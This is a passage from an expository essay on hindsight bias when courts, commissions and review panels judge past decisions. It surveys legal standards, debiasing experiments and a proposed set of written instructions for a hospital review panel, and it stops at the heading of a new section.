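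Jurors also know that people seldom sue when nothing has gone wrong. Gordon cites some evidence, from Arkes and Schipani (1994), that this general knowledge biases people less than the details of the harm do. A bigger difficulty is that one side's lawyers gain by hinting at those details. Splitting the trial can remove evidence the jury needs, such as the fact that the driver in *Sherrod v. Berry* was unarmed. A judge in such a case must either admit part of the outcome at the first stage or let the jury decide a disputed fact without that evidence.

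A split trial needs one person to control the information and another to decide. In a jury trial, the judge can act as the case manager. A judge sitting alone would have to ignore what he or she already knows. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether real judges could do this. The judges read about a consultant who claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some also learned that the consultant had admitted to his lawyer, on tape, that he never asked for the credit. Among judges who did not know about the tape, 25 of 45 (56%) found for the consultant. Among those who knew about it but ruled it privileged, and so had to disregard it, only 7 of 24 (29%) did.

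Gordon considers dividing the work between two judges, but knows of no legal system that allows it and doubts that judges would welcome it. A company or hospital that reviews its own decisions is free to divide the work this way.

American courts more often exclude only part of what happened afterwards. If the owner installs flood barriers a month after the flood, jurors may take this as an admission that barriers were needed all along. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 forbids plaintiffs to use such later precautions to show that the defendant was to blame. Chao points out in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that the rule has many exceptions. A plaintiff's lawyer may mention the barriers to prove that they were feasible or to challenge a witness, while hoping that jurors will treat them as evidence of blame.

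### Hiding which option the defendant chose

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998) suggested a way to stop jurors from inferring too much from the existence of a lawsuit. Suppose a doctor must choose between giving a drug that may cause bleeding and giving no drug, which leaves a risk of stroke. The court would describe both options and their risks without revealing which one the doctor chose. Jurors could guess that something went wrong, but they would not know whether the patient had a bleed or a stroke, so the guess would not count against either option. They would decide which options were acceptable, and the doctor would be liable only for choosing an unacceptable one.

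This works only if either option could have led to the lawsuit. In the flood case, only skipping the precaution could have, because the bakery would have had no reason to sue an owner who bought it. Many decisions that lead to reviews are also about whether to take a safety measure.

Gordon objects that real decisions are seldom a choice between two clearly defined options. If the court presents only the options the defendant considered, jurors can't fault the defendant for failing to think of a better one. If the court adds other options, someone who knows the outcome has to choose them, and will probably think first of whatever would have prevented the harm.

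A pre-decision record helps with this because it lists the options before anyone knows the result. In the invented hospital case, each of the three options in the entry carried its own danger to patients, so reviewers could compare them without knowing which one the chief operating officer had chosen. The entry's first line would have to be removed from the evidence they see, because it reveals the choice. Whether the officer should have thought of a fourth option would need a separate review.

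Gordon proposes something like a police line-up for court-appointed expert witnesses. The expert would receive several detailed cases, only one of them from the lawsuit, and say whether any involved negligence. The others would be difficult decisions that were not negligent. An expert who suspects that one case ended badly would still look for faults, but would not know which case it was. Courts would need a stock of realistic cases in each field, which would be expensive to write but reusable in later lawsuits.

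### Asking about a standard instead of a probability

Courts were dealing with hindsight long before psychologists measured it. *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (Rachlinski, 1998) describes how courts sometimes rely on norms that existed before the harm. For example, a jury might struggle to say how likely a flood had looked beforehand. It can instead ask whether an owner along the river did what a regulation required or what other owners there did, because the flood did not change the answer to either question.

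Complying with a standard protects defendants more in some fields than in others. In ordinary American negligence cases, following a custom or a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a court may still find the defendant negligent. Doctors have stronger protection. According to Rachlinski, they are not liable if their care matched prevailing medical custom.

Company directors have the strongest protection of these groups, through the business judgment rule. Under this rule, an American court will not normally second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if it caused large losses. The court looks mainly at how the directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without properly informing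 themselves about its value. Engert and Goldluecke argue for the rule on economic grounds, saying that directors should not be liable for poor judgment when courts are often wrong about which decisions were poor. The drawback is that directors who gather the right information but reason badly from it usually escape liability.

A standard protects a decision-maker from hindsight only if reviewers can apply it without much judgment. Medical custom is often too unclear for that. Gordon notes that comprehensive, current guidelines exist for only a small minority of conditions and rarely fit a patient exactly. Courts therefore ask experts what the custom was, and the experts usually know what happened to the patient. Reviewers would also need judgment to apply a rule such as "take reasonable care before changing the software", but they would need little to apply "do not switch a ward until 90%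 of its staff have completed training".

Patent law shows how a court can replace a question that is prone to hindsight bias. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious at the time, but many inventions look obvious once someone has explained them. Courts therefore also consider whether the invention met a long-felt need and whether it sold well immediately. These facts are easier to establish than how hard the idea was to think of, but they are imperfect substitutes because good advertising can sell an obvious product.

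### Judges and police searches

The best evidence that a familiar standard can protect a ruling from hindsight comes from studies of police searches. American police generally need "probable cause" to search a car, meaning good enough grounds to expect evidence of a crime. A judge may rule on this before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or after it, when the defence asks the court to exclude what the officer found. The legal test is the same, but after the search the judge knows what it turned up. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the US Supreme Court warned that hindsight was too likely to influence such rulings.

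In another part of their study, Wistrich and colleagues described an officer who noticed a nervous-looking man outside a rock concert and later smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine coming from the man's car. Of 46 judges asked for a warrant, 11 (24%) would have granted it. Another 47 judges learned that the officer had searched the boot without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening. Thirteen of them (28%) ruled the search legal.

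That experiment was too small to be conclusive. If rulings depended on estimated probabilities, and hindsight raised those estimates by the average amount in the meta-analyses (a d of .39), the share of judges finding probable cause would have risen from 24% to about 37%. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 20.5% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points and a 56.5% chance of detecting one of 20. Some judges had also received confusingly worded answer options, although results were similar among judges who received a corrected version.

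Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, followed this up with three experiments on a total of 900 state and federal judges. Judges who knew the result of a search showed hindsight bias when they estimated what it had been likely to find, but they made similar rulings on probable cause to judges who did not know the result.

The 2005 study offers two possible explanations. One is that judges use rules of thumb for common situations, such as rejecting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs, and so don't need to estimate a probability. Gordon adds that judges can learn such rules from warrant requests, where nobody yet knows what a search will find. The other explanation is that judges treat probable cause as a question about acceptable police behaviour instead of likelihood. The law leaves room for this because the Supreme Court has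 refused to say what probability is required (Kerr, 2011).

If rules of thumb protect judges, knowing the outcome should affect people who lack those rules when they judge a search, and it should affect judges when they face a question their rules don't cover. Other experiments fit both predictions. Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) found that mock jurors were less likely to hold police liable for a search if it had produced evidence of a crime. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges considered a criminal negligence case. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and more often found negligence. In law professor Gregory Mandel's 2006 experiment on patents, mock jurors who knew the invention were more likely to call it obvious than those who did not.

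| Who decided | Legality of a police search | Foreseeability or obviousness |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rulings did not change noticeably (Rachlinski and colleagues) | Found negligence more often (Palo Alto University) |
| Mock jurors | Favoured the police more when the search succeeded (Casper and colleagues) | Called the invention obvious more often (Mandel) |

Mandel's result contrasts most clearly with the search cases because obviousness is itself a question about foresight. Someone who overestimates how easy an invention was to foresee is already close to calling it obvious. However, his mock jurors and the judges were different kinds of people answering different questions. The other two results test the explanation better because each changes only the question or only the kind of person.

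The pattern favours rules of thumb over the idea that probable cause is a different kind of question, since that idea doesn't explain why mock jurors were affected. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments used different cases and the mock jurors were deciding whether police should pay damages. Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), in *Search and Reflect*, also found that people who knew the result of a vehicle search were more likely to find probable cause, so the legal question alone does not prevent the effect. Experience made no difference in the 2005 study, which fits the rules-of-thumb explanation less well, because judges who had ruled on more searches might be expected to have firmer rules. Perhaps new judges learn the rules from earlier court decisions. A better test would give judges some familiar searches and some so unusual that no rule covers them. If the explanation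 is right, knowing the result should change rulings only on the unusual ones.

Judges who rule on a warrant before the search cannot be influenced by its result, but they can still rule badly. *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), a study of search warrants in Utah, examined a random sample in detail and found cases where the review process had clearly failed.

### When the standard itself is poor

The main objection to fixed standards is that a whole profession can have a bad one. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners did not yet provide radios. The court still held the tugs' owners liable, because an industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If following custom had been a complete defence, tug owners could have avoided liability by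 all remaining equally careless.

A poor standard can also make people too cautious. Rachlinski describes the "legal list" of investments that English courts adopted for trustees in the eighteenth century. Trustees were not liable for losses on listed investments, but they had to repay losses on any others. The list at first contained only government bonds, so trustees tended to keep to low-risk investments that paid little. The rule did not remove hindsight either, because trustees' liability for unlisted investments still depended on whether those investments lost money.

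Rachlinski suggests that courts did worse in trust cases than elsewhere because judges usually decide these cases themselves, and people notice biases more readily in others than in themselves. When judges write rules for juries, they are considering other people's judgment. A review panel that writes its own rules may also overlook its own biases, which is a good reason to let another group write them.

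The hospital case shows that a decision can meet the conditions set for it in advance and still overlook a serious risk. The pre-decision record listed two conditions for going ahead, one on the software's speed and one on staff training. Neither concerned dosing errors, the one serious fault that the trial had revealed. If the officer met both conditions, a reviewer who checked only for compliance would approve the decision without asking why nobody had set a condition on dosing errors.

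Asking that question after the overdose reintroduces hindsight bias, because a missing condition is easy to spot once a patient has been harmed. One solution is to review the standard separately from the person who followed it. The hospital can immediately tighten its conditions for future decisions, using everything it learned from the accident. Before blaming the officer for the old conditions, it should give the trial results to people who don't know about the overdose and ask them what conditions they would set. If most of them include a limit on wrong doses, it is fair to criticize the officer for leaving it out.

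Breaking a standard does not prove that a decision was bad. An officer who moved a ward to a new system with 88% of its staff trained, rather than the required 90%, may have chosen the safer course if the old system had begun losing orders. Reviewers need to know why the officer departed from the standard, preferably from a note written at the time.

### Requiring clearer proof before assigning blame

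Commissions of inquiry often review decisions for which there is no usable standard. Gordon regards such commissions as especially exposed to hindsight bias, because they examine disasters that everyone knows about and that have few close comparisons. Some also have to judge whether a disaster was predictable, and hindsight distorts that judgment. For example, an Israeli commission that reported in 1983 on a massacre in Beirut had to decide whether anyone could and should have predicted it.

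According to its 2008 report, the Winograd Commission, which examined Israel's conduct of the 2006 war in Lebanon, tried to counter hindsight by withholding criticism unless a fault was "clear and evident from the facts". Gordon thinks a commission that sincerely sets itself such a rule will probably be more lenient, but reviewers who see no need for leniency may not respond to a rule imposed from outside.

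The equivalent in court is to raise the standard of proof. A plaintiff in an American negligence case normally wins if the evidence favors their side even slightly. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, among others, suggested requiring "clear and convincing" evidence instead, which people usually take to mean about 70% certainty. Rachlinski objects that this doesn't remove the bias and may correct for it too little or too much. The table uses invented cases to show why. Without bias, each case would need more than 50% certainty to succeed.

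| True strength of the case | Added by hindsight | Apparent strength | Result if 70% is required | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 points | 65% | Defendant wins | No, too lenient |
| 45% | 20 points | 65% | Defendant wins | Yes |
| 45% | 30 points | 75% | Plaintiff wins | No, too harsh |

No single figure can correct all three cases, because hindsight bias tends to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely. A fixed adjustment would tend to be too small after a freak accident and too large after a predictable one. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, adds that some of what looks like hindsight bias is people rationally using the outcome to infer what someone else believed. An adjustment that cancelled the outcome's whole effect on judgment would also cancel this rational inference.

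Raising the standard may also have little effect. Gordon cites a 1985 study by Kagehiro and Clark as evidence that the official standard of proof makes no difference to jury verdicts. A stricter standard would also let even more poor decisions escape criticism because they turned out well, as in the chest-pain case that Dutch doctors rated more favorably when the outcome was good.

Another weakness of the Winograd rule is that hindsight can make a fault look clear. More than half of the participants who knew about the flood thought it had been likely enough to make the owner negligent. A commission can make the standard of a "clear" fault harder to meet by saying in advance what evidence it will require. It might criticise an official for ignoring a warning only if a document from the time shows that the official noticed the warning and could have acted on it. But this requirement would also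 reward officials who avoid writing things down, so failing to keep a required record should itself count as a fault.

When a commission chooses not to criticise someone's decision, it should state in its report whether it found the decision sound or could not establish a fault. Otherwise, readers may take its silence as approval. The commission can recommend changes in either case, because a government does not need to prove that a general was negligent before improving how it supplies its troops.

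## Instructions for reviewers who already know the outcome

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is often impossible. By the time a hospital appoints a panel to investigate an overdose, most of its senior staff will have heard about it. The hospital can still instruct the panel on how to think about the case, which costs almost nothing. Most of the instructions researchers have tested do not help, but the more successful ones usually have reviewers write down something specific.

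### Appeals that have failed

The simplest instruction is to disregard the outcome. It had little effect on the students in Fischhoff's original experiments, who still overestimated how likely the reported outcome had been. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with the correct answers and asked how they would have responded without the answers. According to Gordon, prompting participants to try harder made no difference.

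Explaining the bias has worked no better. Pohl and Hell (1996) had people make estimates, learn the correct answers and then try to recall their original figures. Detailed information about hindsight bias did not stop their recollections from leaning towards the answers. The researchers also showed participants their original estimates alongside their recollections before giving them more tasks of the same kind, but this feedback did not reduce the bias.

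In Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), participants knew what some companies had earned and were offered money to guess accurately what less informed people had forecast. The guesses leaned towards the true earnings, and neither payment nor feedback helped. The evaluators in Wu and colleagues' study of blurred photos could also earn extra for accuracy but were still biased. In a study of audit judgments, Kennedy (1995) told participants they would have to answer for their performance. This did not reduce the bias either, and the more experienced participants were no less biased than the others.

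Gordon reports that discussion had no effect on the bias when Bukszar and Connolly (1988) and Stahlberg and colleagues (1995) tested groups that had to talk until they agreed. Discussion can cancel out errors that differ from one person to the next, but if every member of a panel overestimates a risk by about ten points, the panel probably will too.

Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, suggest why incentives so rarely improve judgment. Extra effort helps only people who already have a suitable strategy, and the rest "just do the wrong thing with more gusto". A reviewer can try hard to forget the overdose but has no method for doing so. Gordon compares the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see even when they know it is one.

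A newer study, Conklin's 2022 law article *I knew it all along* (which shares its title with the dissertation on written work), did find that a warning helped. It tested an instruction that jurors hear before the evidence. The instruction, quoted in JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, told jurors that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened, and asked them to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome would. People who received it gave significantly lower estimates of how likely the behaviour had been to cause injury than people who reviewed the same cases without it.

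This warning may have worked because of its timing. If people fit each fact to the outcome as they learn it, a warning has to come before the facts. The experiment on newspaper-style articles about a dam is consistent with this, since instructions reduced the hints of disaster only when writers received them before starting. However, lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. Jurors who hear that people's estimates are usually too high may lower their own without reading the evidence any differently. Only a comparison with a foresight group can show whether jurors lowered their estimates by the right amount.

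Imagining someone who doesn't know the outcome is also unreliable. In *Taking a naïve other's perspective to debias the hindsight bias* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021), participants watched blurred images gradually clear until they could name the object. They then watched the same sequence again and judged when they had first recognised the object and when someone new to it would. Thinking of another adult removed the bias in some tests but not in others. When participants thought of a child, they overcorrected. Han and colleagues suspect that these participants were applying a rule that adults know best, and had not accepted how little they themselves had known.

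### Writing down how else the case might have ended

Asking people to consider the opposite has a better record. Gordon calls it the most consistently successful of the general techniques, provided that people actually list other outcomes or reasons for them.

In an early test by Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), people who knew how a scientific experiment had come out thought the result more predictable than people who did not. The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when those who knew the result had to consider how they would have explained the opposite one.

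In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) tried the technique on neuropsychologists, who read a patient's history and considered three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then stated the probability they would have given each one without knowing. Others did the same but also wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. The bias was less common among those who wrote reasons. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) cites this study and the 1977 study as evidence that the strategy weakens the bias without eliminating it.

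Telling people to think of alternatives, without making them write any, may not be enough. The flood experiment that Rachlinski described comes from Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). The defendant was a city that had not hired staff to tend a bridge through the winter. One group decided in advance, a second knew about the flood, and a third knew about the flood but received an extra instruction. According to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), the third group watched the same slide show of a trial, but at the end the judge cautioned them about estimating the likelihood of an event they knew had happened and asked them to think about other ways things could have turned out.

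The instruction made almost no difference. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 56% of jurors who received it found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not. Among people who decided before the outcome was known, only about 24% thought the precaution was necessary.

Gordon concludes from this experiment that people must list the alternatives for the technique to work. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small study. The percentages fit groups of 26 and 25 people, so the experiment could have failed to detect a drop of nearly 30 points in the liability rate, or a rise of about 25. People also received the instruction after the evidence, and that timing may explain why the experiment detected no effect. A review panel still has a practical reason to prefer writing, because a chairperson can check whether members wrote down an alternative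 but not whether they thought of one.

Listing might help for several reasons, and these affect what a panel should ask for. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, studied predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. They describe earlier experiments in which people read a psychiatric patient's history and explained in writing why the patient might later have committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made people think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Investigators who begin by asking "Why did this happen?" might be affected in a similar way.

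Having people explain a second outcome reduces this effect. They may be averaging the two outcomes, or they may become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman thought instead that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that events were hard to predict, so they start to imagine further outcomes for themselves.

To tell these explanations apart, they used events with more than two possible outcomes. For example, a pupil who moves from special education to an ordinary class might do better, do worse or stay the same. Someone who averages the outcomes they explain will be more optimistic after explaining "better" and "the same" than after explaining "worse" and "the same". Someone who imagines further outcomes should make much the same prediction in both cases. In two experiments, explaining any second outcome improved people's judgments, even if it was not the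 opposite of the first, and participants considered outcomes they had not been asked to explain. In a third experiment, it mattered how plausible the second outcome seemed.

A reviewer therefore doesn't have to imagine the exact reverse of an accident. After an overdose, "a pharmacist notices the wrong dose and cancels it" is a more believable alternative than "the new software works perfectly", and probably more useful. These experiments did not test people who already knew the outcome, but Roese and Vohs similarly conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias.

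### Whether too many alternatives make the bias worse

Sanna and colleagues tested whether listing ten alternatives helps more than listing two, using Fischhoff's passage on the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Students learned that one side had won, then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. A foresight group read the passage without an ending. The second experiment added a group that learned the ending but listed nothing. The table gives the average probability for the reported victory or, in the foresight group, for a victory by one side or the other.

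| Group | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight group | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Knew the ending, listed nothing | Not included | 58.2% |
| Knew the ending, asked for two alternatives | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Knew the ending, asked for ten alternatives | 75.9% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, asking for ten alternatives raised the bias from about 10 points to about 20. Sanna and colleagues explain this by saying that students drew conclusions from how hard the task was. A student who finds it hard to think of ways for the Gurkhas to win may conclude that there weren't many. Students asked for ten alternatives listed only 6.7 on average in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. In the second experiment, their median difficulty rating was 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for students asked for two.

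Listing two alternatives may not have removed the bias. The students who did so did not differ significantly from the foresight group, but their estimates were still higher in both experiments, by 10.5 and 6 points. Together, the experiments give a remaining bias of about 7 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Listing two alternatives also did not reduce the bias significantly compared with listing none. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that a short list helps, though it agrees with the earlier studies.

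A simpler explanation for the results is that people who need ten ideas may run out of good ones. One student, for example, suggested assassinating British commanders. Schwarz and colleagues answer this with experiments on other judgments. In one, people who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. But when the experimenters attributed the difficulty of recall to background music, those who recalled more examples gave themselves higher ratings. In another experiment, people who only read somebody else's list found a long list more persuasive than a short one. A long list may therefore be safer if one person compiles it and the rest of the panel only read it, though that experiment did not concern hindsight.

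*Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, asked people for 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless participants attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. Then the results tended toward less bias.

There is serious reason to doubt these findings. Lawrence Sanna, the lead author of both papers, resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012. According to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012), another psychologist had given him, his co-authors and his previous university evidence of odd statistical patterns in his work. Journals later retracted eight of his papers, but neither of the hindsight papers. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific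 Misconduct* lists one of the eight as a study of how changing feelings of ease affect judgments of the past, a subject close to that of the hindsight papers.

*Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post by Uli Schimmack on the Replication Index blog, compares Sanna's unretracted results with other research on how easily ideas come to mind. All nine effects from Sanna's papers were larger than one standard deviation, and Schimmack calculates that chance is very unlikely to explain why they were so much larger than other researchers' effects. In the two experiments in the table, listing ten alternatives instead of two made a difference of about 1.2 and 1.1 standard deviations, while hindsight bias itself averages about 0.4. Schimmack adds that there have been no credible replications.

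Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote the hindsight papers, replied in the comments that he had no reason to think the pattern would fail to replicate, since it agreed with many other studies. He argued that the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the topic and the people. He was not present when Sanna ran the experiments. Schwarz may be right about the general theory, but nobody should rely on the data behind the claim that long lists make hindsight bias worse until an independent team repeats the experiments.

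A panel doesn't have to accept that claim to ask for just two alternatives. Arkes and colleagues needed only one reason for each diagnosis, and nothing in the other studies suggests that a reviewer has to write ten.

### Counting similar cases

Listing alternatives depends on what a reviewer can imagine. Gordon proposes a method that relies less on imagination, based on a procedure that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed to improve predictions. The reviewer first finds a group of comparable cases and works out how often they ended the same way. The reviewer then makes an intuitive estimate for the case under review and moves it towards the group's average. The less reliable such intuitions have been, the further the estimate should move.

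Suppose that 50 similar hospitals changed their drug-ordering software and two of them had a serious dosing error within three months, a rate of 4%. A reviewer who knows about the overdose feels that the risk in this case must have been 30%. If reviewers' intuitions have had little predictive value, the reviewer might keep only a fifth of the difference, which gives a corrected estimate of 4 + 0.2 × 26, or about 9%. That is still about three times the chief operating officer's forecast of 3%, but it is a much weaker basis for criticism than 30%.

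Hindsight can still influence the choice of comparable cases. After an overdose caused by a wrong unit, a reviewer may want to count only hospitals whose trials had revealed unit errors. Someone who does not know about the overdose would choose the comparison group more fairly. Some decisions have no useful comparisons, and Gordon gives the war with the Gurkhas as an example.

She is more sceptical of asking reviewers to do a full decision analysis, in which they work out the probability and value of every possible result of each option. This might remind them of the other choices, but it also requires them to study one case in detail, where they may find more support for the outcome they already know. Nobody seems to have tested either method against hindsight bias.

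### Asking whom the opposite decision could have harmed

Reviewers who accept that an outcome was unlikely may still blame the decider for it. The students who rated the heart operation knew that the risk of death was 8%, so they would have learned nothing new about the odds by imagining that the patient had survived. In a different exercise, reviewers consider the option the decider rejected and what could have gone wrong with it.

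In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997) tested this on 157 American state judges. In the case, a company was suing an auditor for misjudging the prospects of a business the company had bought. Judges who knew about the bad outcome rated the auditor more harshly than judges who did not. The researchers tried two remedies. One of them, listing alternative outcomes, had helped the neuropsychologists but did not work on the judges.

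The other remedy did work. Judges listed everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. For example, if an auditor is too gloomy about a healthy company, its lenders may withdraw and its employees may lose their jobs. Judges who made this list rated the auditor about as favourably as judges who had not been told the outcome.

Gordon reports that Anderson and colleagues tentatively attribute this failure to judges' experience of reasoning backwards from events, which may make them unwilling to consider hypothetical endings. Her own, simpler explanation is that people pay more attention to bad outcomes than to good ones, so imagining that the company had prospered may not offset its actual failure, whereas imagining harm to other people might. Because the experiment did not ask judges to estimate probabilities, it is also unclear whether the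 stakeholder list made the company's failure look harder to foresee or only made the auditor's choice look more reasonable. In the second case, the list reduced outcome bias but not hindsight bias.

Gordon asks whether the exercise would also work when both options could harm the same person. In the heart case, a reviewer would write that without the operation the man would have remained in pain and unable to work, and could have expected to live to 65 instead of 70. The exercise helps less when the opposite decision would only have cost money. If the city had hired the staff and no flood had come, for example, it would have lost only their wages.

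Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested more direct instructions, also in a case against an auditor. The version that Gordon describes most fully stressed the damage to the auditor's career and finances if jurors found the auditor responsible for not foreseeing a client's failure. It effectively eliminated the outcome effect. The researchers compared it to fighting fire with fire and intended it mainly as an argument for defence lawyers. They also had success with an instruction stressing how unfair it is to judge conduct by its outcome.

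These successes are surprising after so many failed warnings. One possible reason is that they involved rating conduct. People may be unable to recover the probability they would have given an event, but still be able to decide that bad luck should not count against someone. Even so, intending to ignore the outcome is not enough, since four of Baron and Hershey's participants were sure they had ignored the outcomes when they had not.

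### Correcting a judgment or adding an opposite bias

The harm an auditor would suffer from losing a case has no bearing on whether the audit was careful. Jurors who rate the auditor more kindly after hearing about that harm have added sympathy to whatever they felt about the failure, without assessing the audit any better. Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposed that the outcome effect comes from feelings, because jurors treat their distress at a bad outcome as a sign that the auditor is to blame. If so, Clarkson and colleagues' instruction may work by using sympathy for the auditor to offset that distress.

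Such a balance is unstable. Gordon points out that an injured plaintiff can also appeal to sympathy, and will often get more than the defendant. In a hospital review, a panel that hears about the doctor's career will also hear about the patient's family, and its verdict may depend on which account moved it more.

Asking who else could have suffered is easier to justify, because the decider should have considered those people at the time. But the exercise may not be correcting an error, even if it brings reviewers' ratings into line with those of a foresight group, whose members don't know the outcome. Suppose a foresight group rates an audit at 4.6, reviewers who know of the failure rate it at 3.8, and reviewers who know of the failure but also list the people at risk rate it at 4.6. The list may have removed the effect of the outcome, or it may add 0.8 to anybody's rating. Researchers could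 test this by giving the exercise to a second foresight group. If that group's rating stays near 4.6, the list is correcting the error. If it rises to 5.4, the list makes all reviewers more lenient, and the match was a coincidence.

Telling reviewers to be more lenient in general does harm when the decision-maker really was careless. In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) argue that people should usually react to a bad outcome, because it is often some evidence of negligence. They compared how much people changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes's rule, given each person's prior belief. People reacted too strongly when the correct probability of negligence was low and too little when it was high. Peecher and Piercey call the second error reverse outcome bias. They attribute both errors to a general tendency to treat small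 probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, found that most of the remedies from earlier research reduce the error below a probability of about 40% but increase it above that point. As an invented example, suppose two reviewers each learn of a failure that is five times as likely after a careless audit as after a careful one.

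| | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of carelessness before learning of the failure | 10% | 50% |
| Correct probability afterwards | 36% | 83% |
| What the reviewer believes | 50% | 70% |
| Belief after an instruction that lowers it by 14 points | 36% | 56% |

The instruction exactly corrects the first reviewer's error, but it increases the second reviewer's excess leniency from 13 points to 27. Across many cases, it would protect careful auditors from weak claims, but it would also help careless auditors escape strong ones.

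Grenier and colleagues also designed a remedy that reduced both errors, provided evaluators received it early. For a review panel, it is probably safest to avoid telling members to be merciful, and to ask them to say when they are using the outcome as evidence.

### A form of words for a review panel

The instruction below is for reviewers who know the outcome and have a decision-time file. The chairperson reads the first line aloud before anyone opens the file. Each reviewer answers the remaining lines separately in writing before the group discusses the case.

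| Instruction | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "You know how this case ended, so that ending will look more likely than it did at the time. Read each document as if you did not know." | Jurors who heard a similar warning before the evidence gave lower estimates of risk in Conklin's study. |
| "Write down two other ways the case could plausibly have ended, and one fact in the file that pointed to each." | Writing reasons for other diagnoses reduced the bias among Arkes and colleagues' neuropsychologists. Hirt and Markman found that the alternative must be plausible. |
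| "Write down whom the main alternative could have harmed if it had gone badly." | This brought judges' ratings level with those of colleagues who did not know the outcome, as Anderson and colleagues found. |
| "Grade the decision on what the decider knew or could have found out. It is unfair to change the grade because of good or bad luck." | Clarkson and colleagues reduced the outcome effect by stressing this unfairness. |
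| "If the ending changes your view of what the decider knew or did, name the fact and explain why." | Peecher and Piercey found that people sometimes give outcomes too little weight as evidence. |

The first line has the weakest support because similar requests failed in Fischhoff's experiments, but it takes only a few seconds to read aloud. Nobody has tested the five lines together.

In the invented hospital case, a reviewer might write on the second line that a pharmacist could have caught the wrong dose, as pharmacists had caught all four wrong doses in the trial. The new system could also have failed for several hours, which the officer had thought much more likely than serious harm to a patient. For the third line, the main alternative was to delay the switch in intensive care by four weeks. Staff who moved between wards would then have had to use two systems, and might have confused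 the two and given a patient the wrong dose.

The reviewer may still conclude that the officer should have delayed. The wrong doses in the trial and the lack of any test in intensive care were on file before the overdose, so the reviewer can use them without relying on the outcome. If the reviewer writes under the fifth line that the overdose proves the officer knew about the wrong units, the chairperson can ask for a document that shows this, and the timeline contains none.

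## Choosing which decisions to review and testing the reviewers

A panel that follows all these instructions can still mislead its organisation if it reviews only failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 200 were careless and failed 10% of the time, while 800 were careful and failed 2% of the time. A panel that graded all 36 failures correctly would find 20 careless decisions and 16 careful ones. Managers who read that 56% of the reviewed decisions were careless may conclude that most of their staff's decisions are careless, when the true share is 20%. The panel would also never see the 180 careless decisions that turned out well, so someone who decides carelessly has a 90% chance of hearing nothing about it and may take the silence as approval.

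A panel that reviews only failures can't tell what causes failure either. Suppose managers approved 27 of the 36 failed decisions after a single meeting. The panel might recommend a second meeting for every decision. But if managers also approved 723 of the 964 successful decisions after a single meeting, the share is 75% in both groups, and nothing suggests that a second meeting would have helped.

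Organisations tend to choose cases this way because people think severe harm deserves more investigation. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, had 212 people read about three hospital incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose), each with the findings of an investigation. The researchers kept the events and their causes the same and varied only the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 when there was little or no harm, 4.48 after severe harm and 4.73 after a death. Yet a hospital could have learned as much from the least harmful version. Gordon also cites several studies that found stronger hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, so choosing failures for review means choosing the cases that reviewers are most likely to misjudge.

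### What to review besides failures

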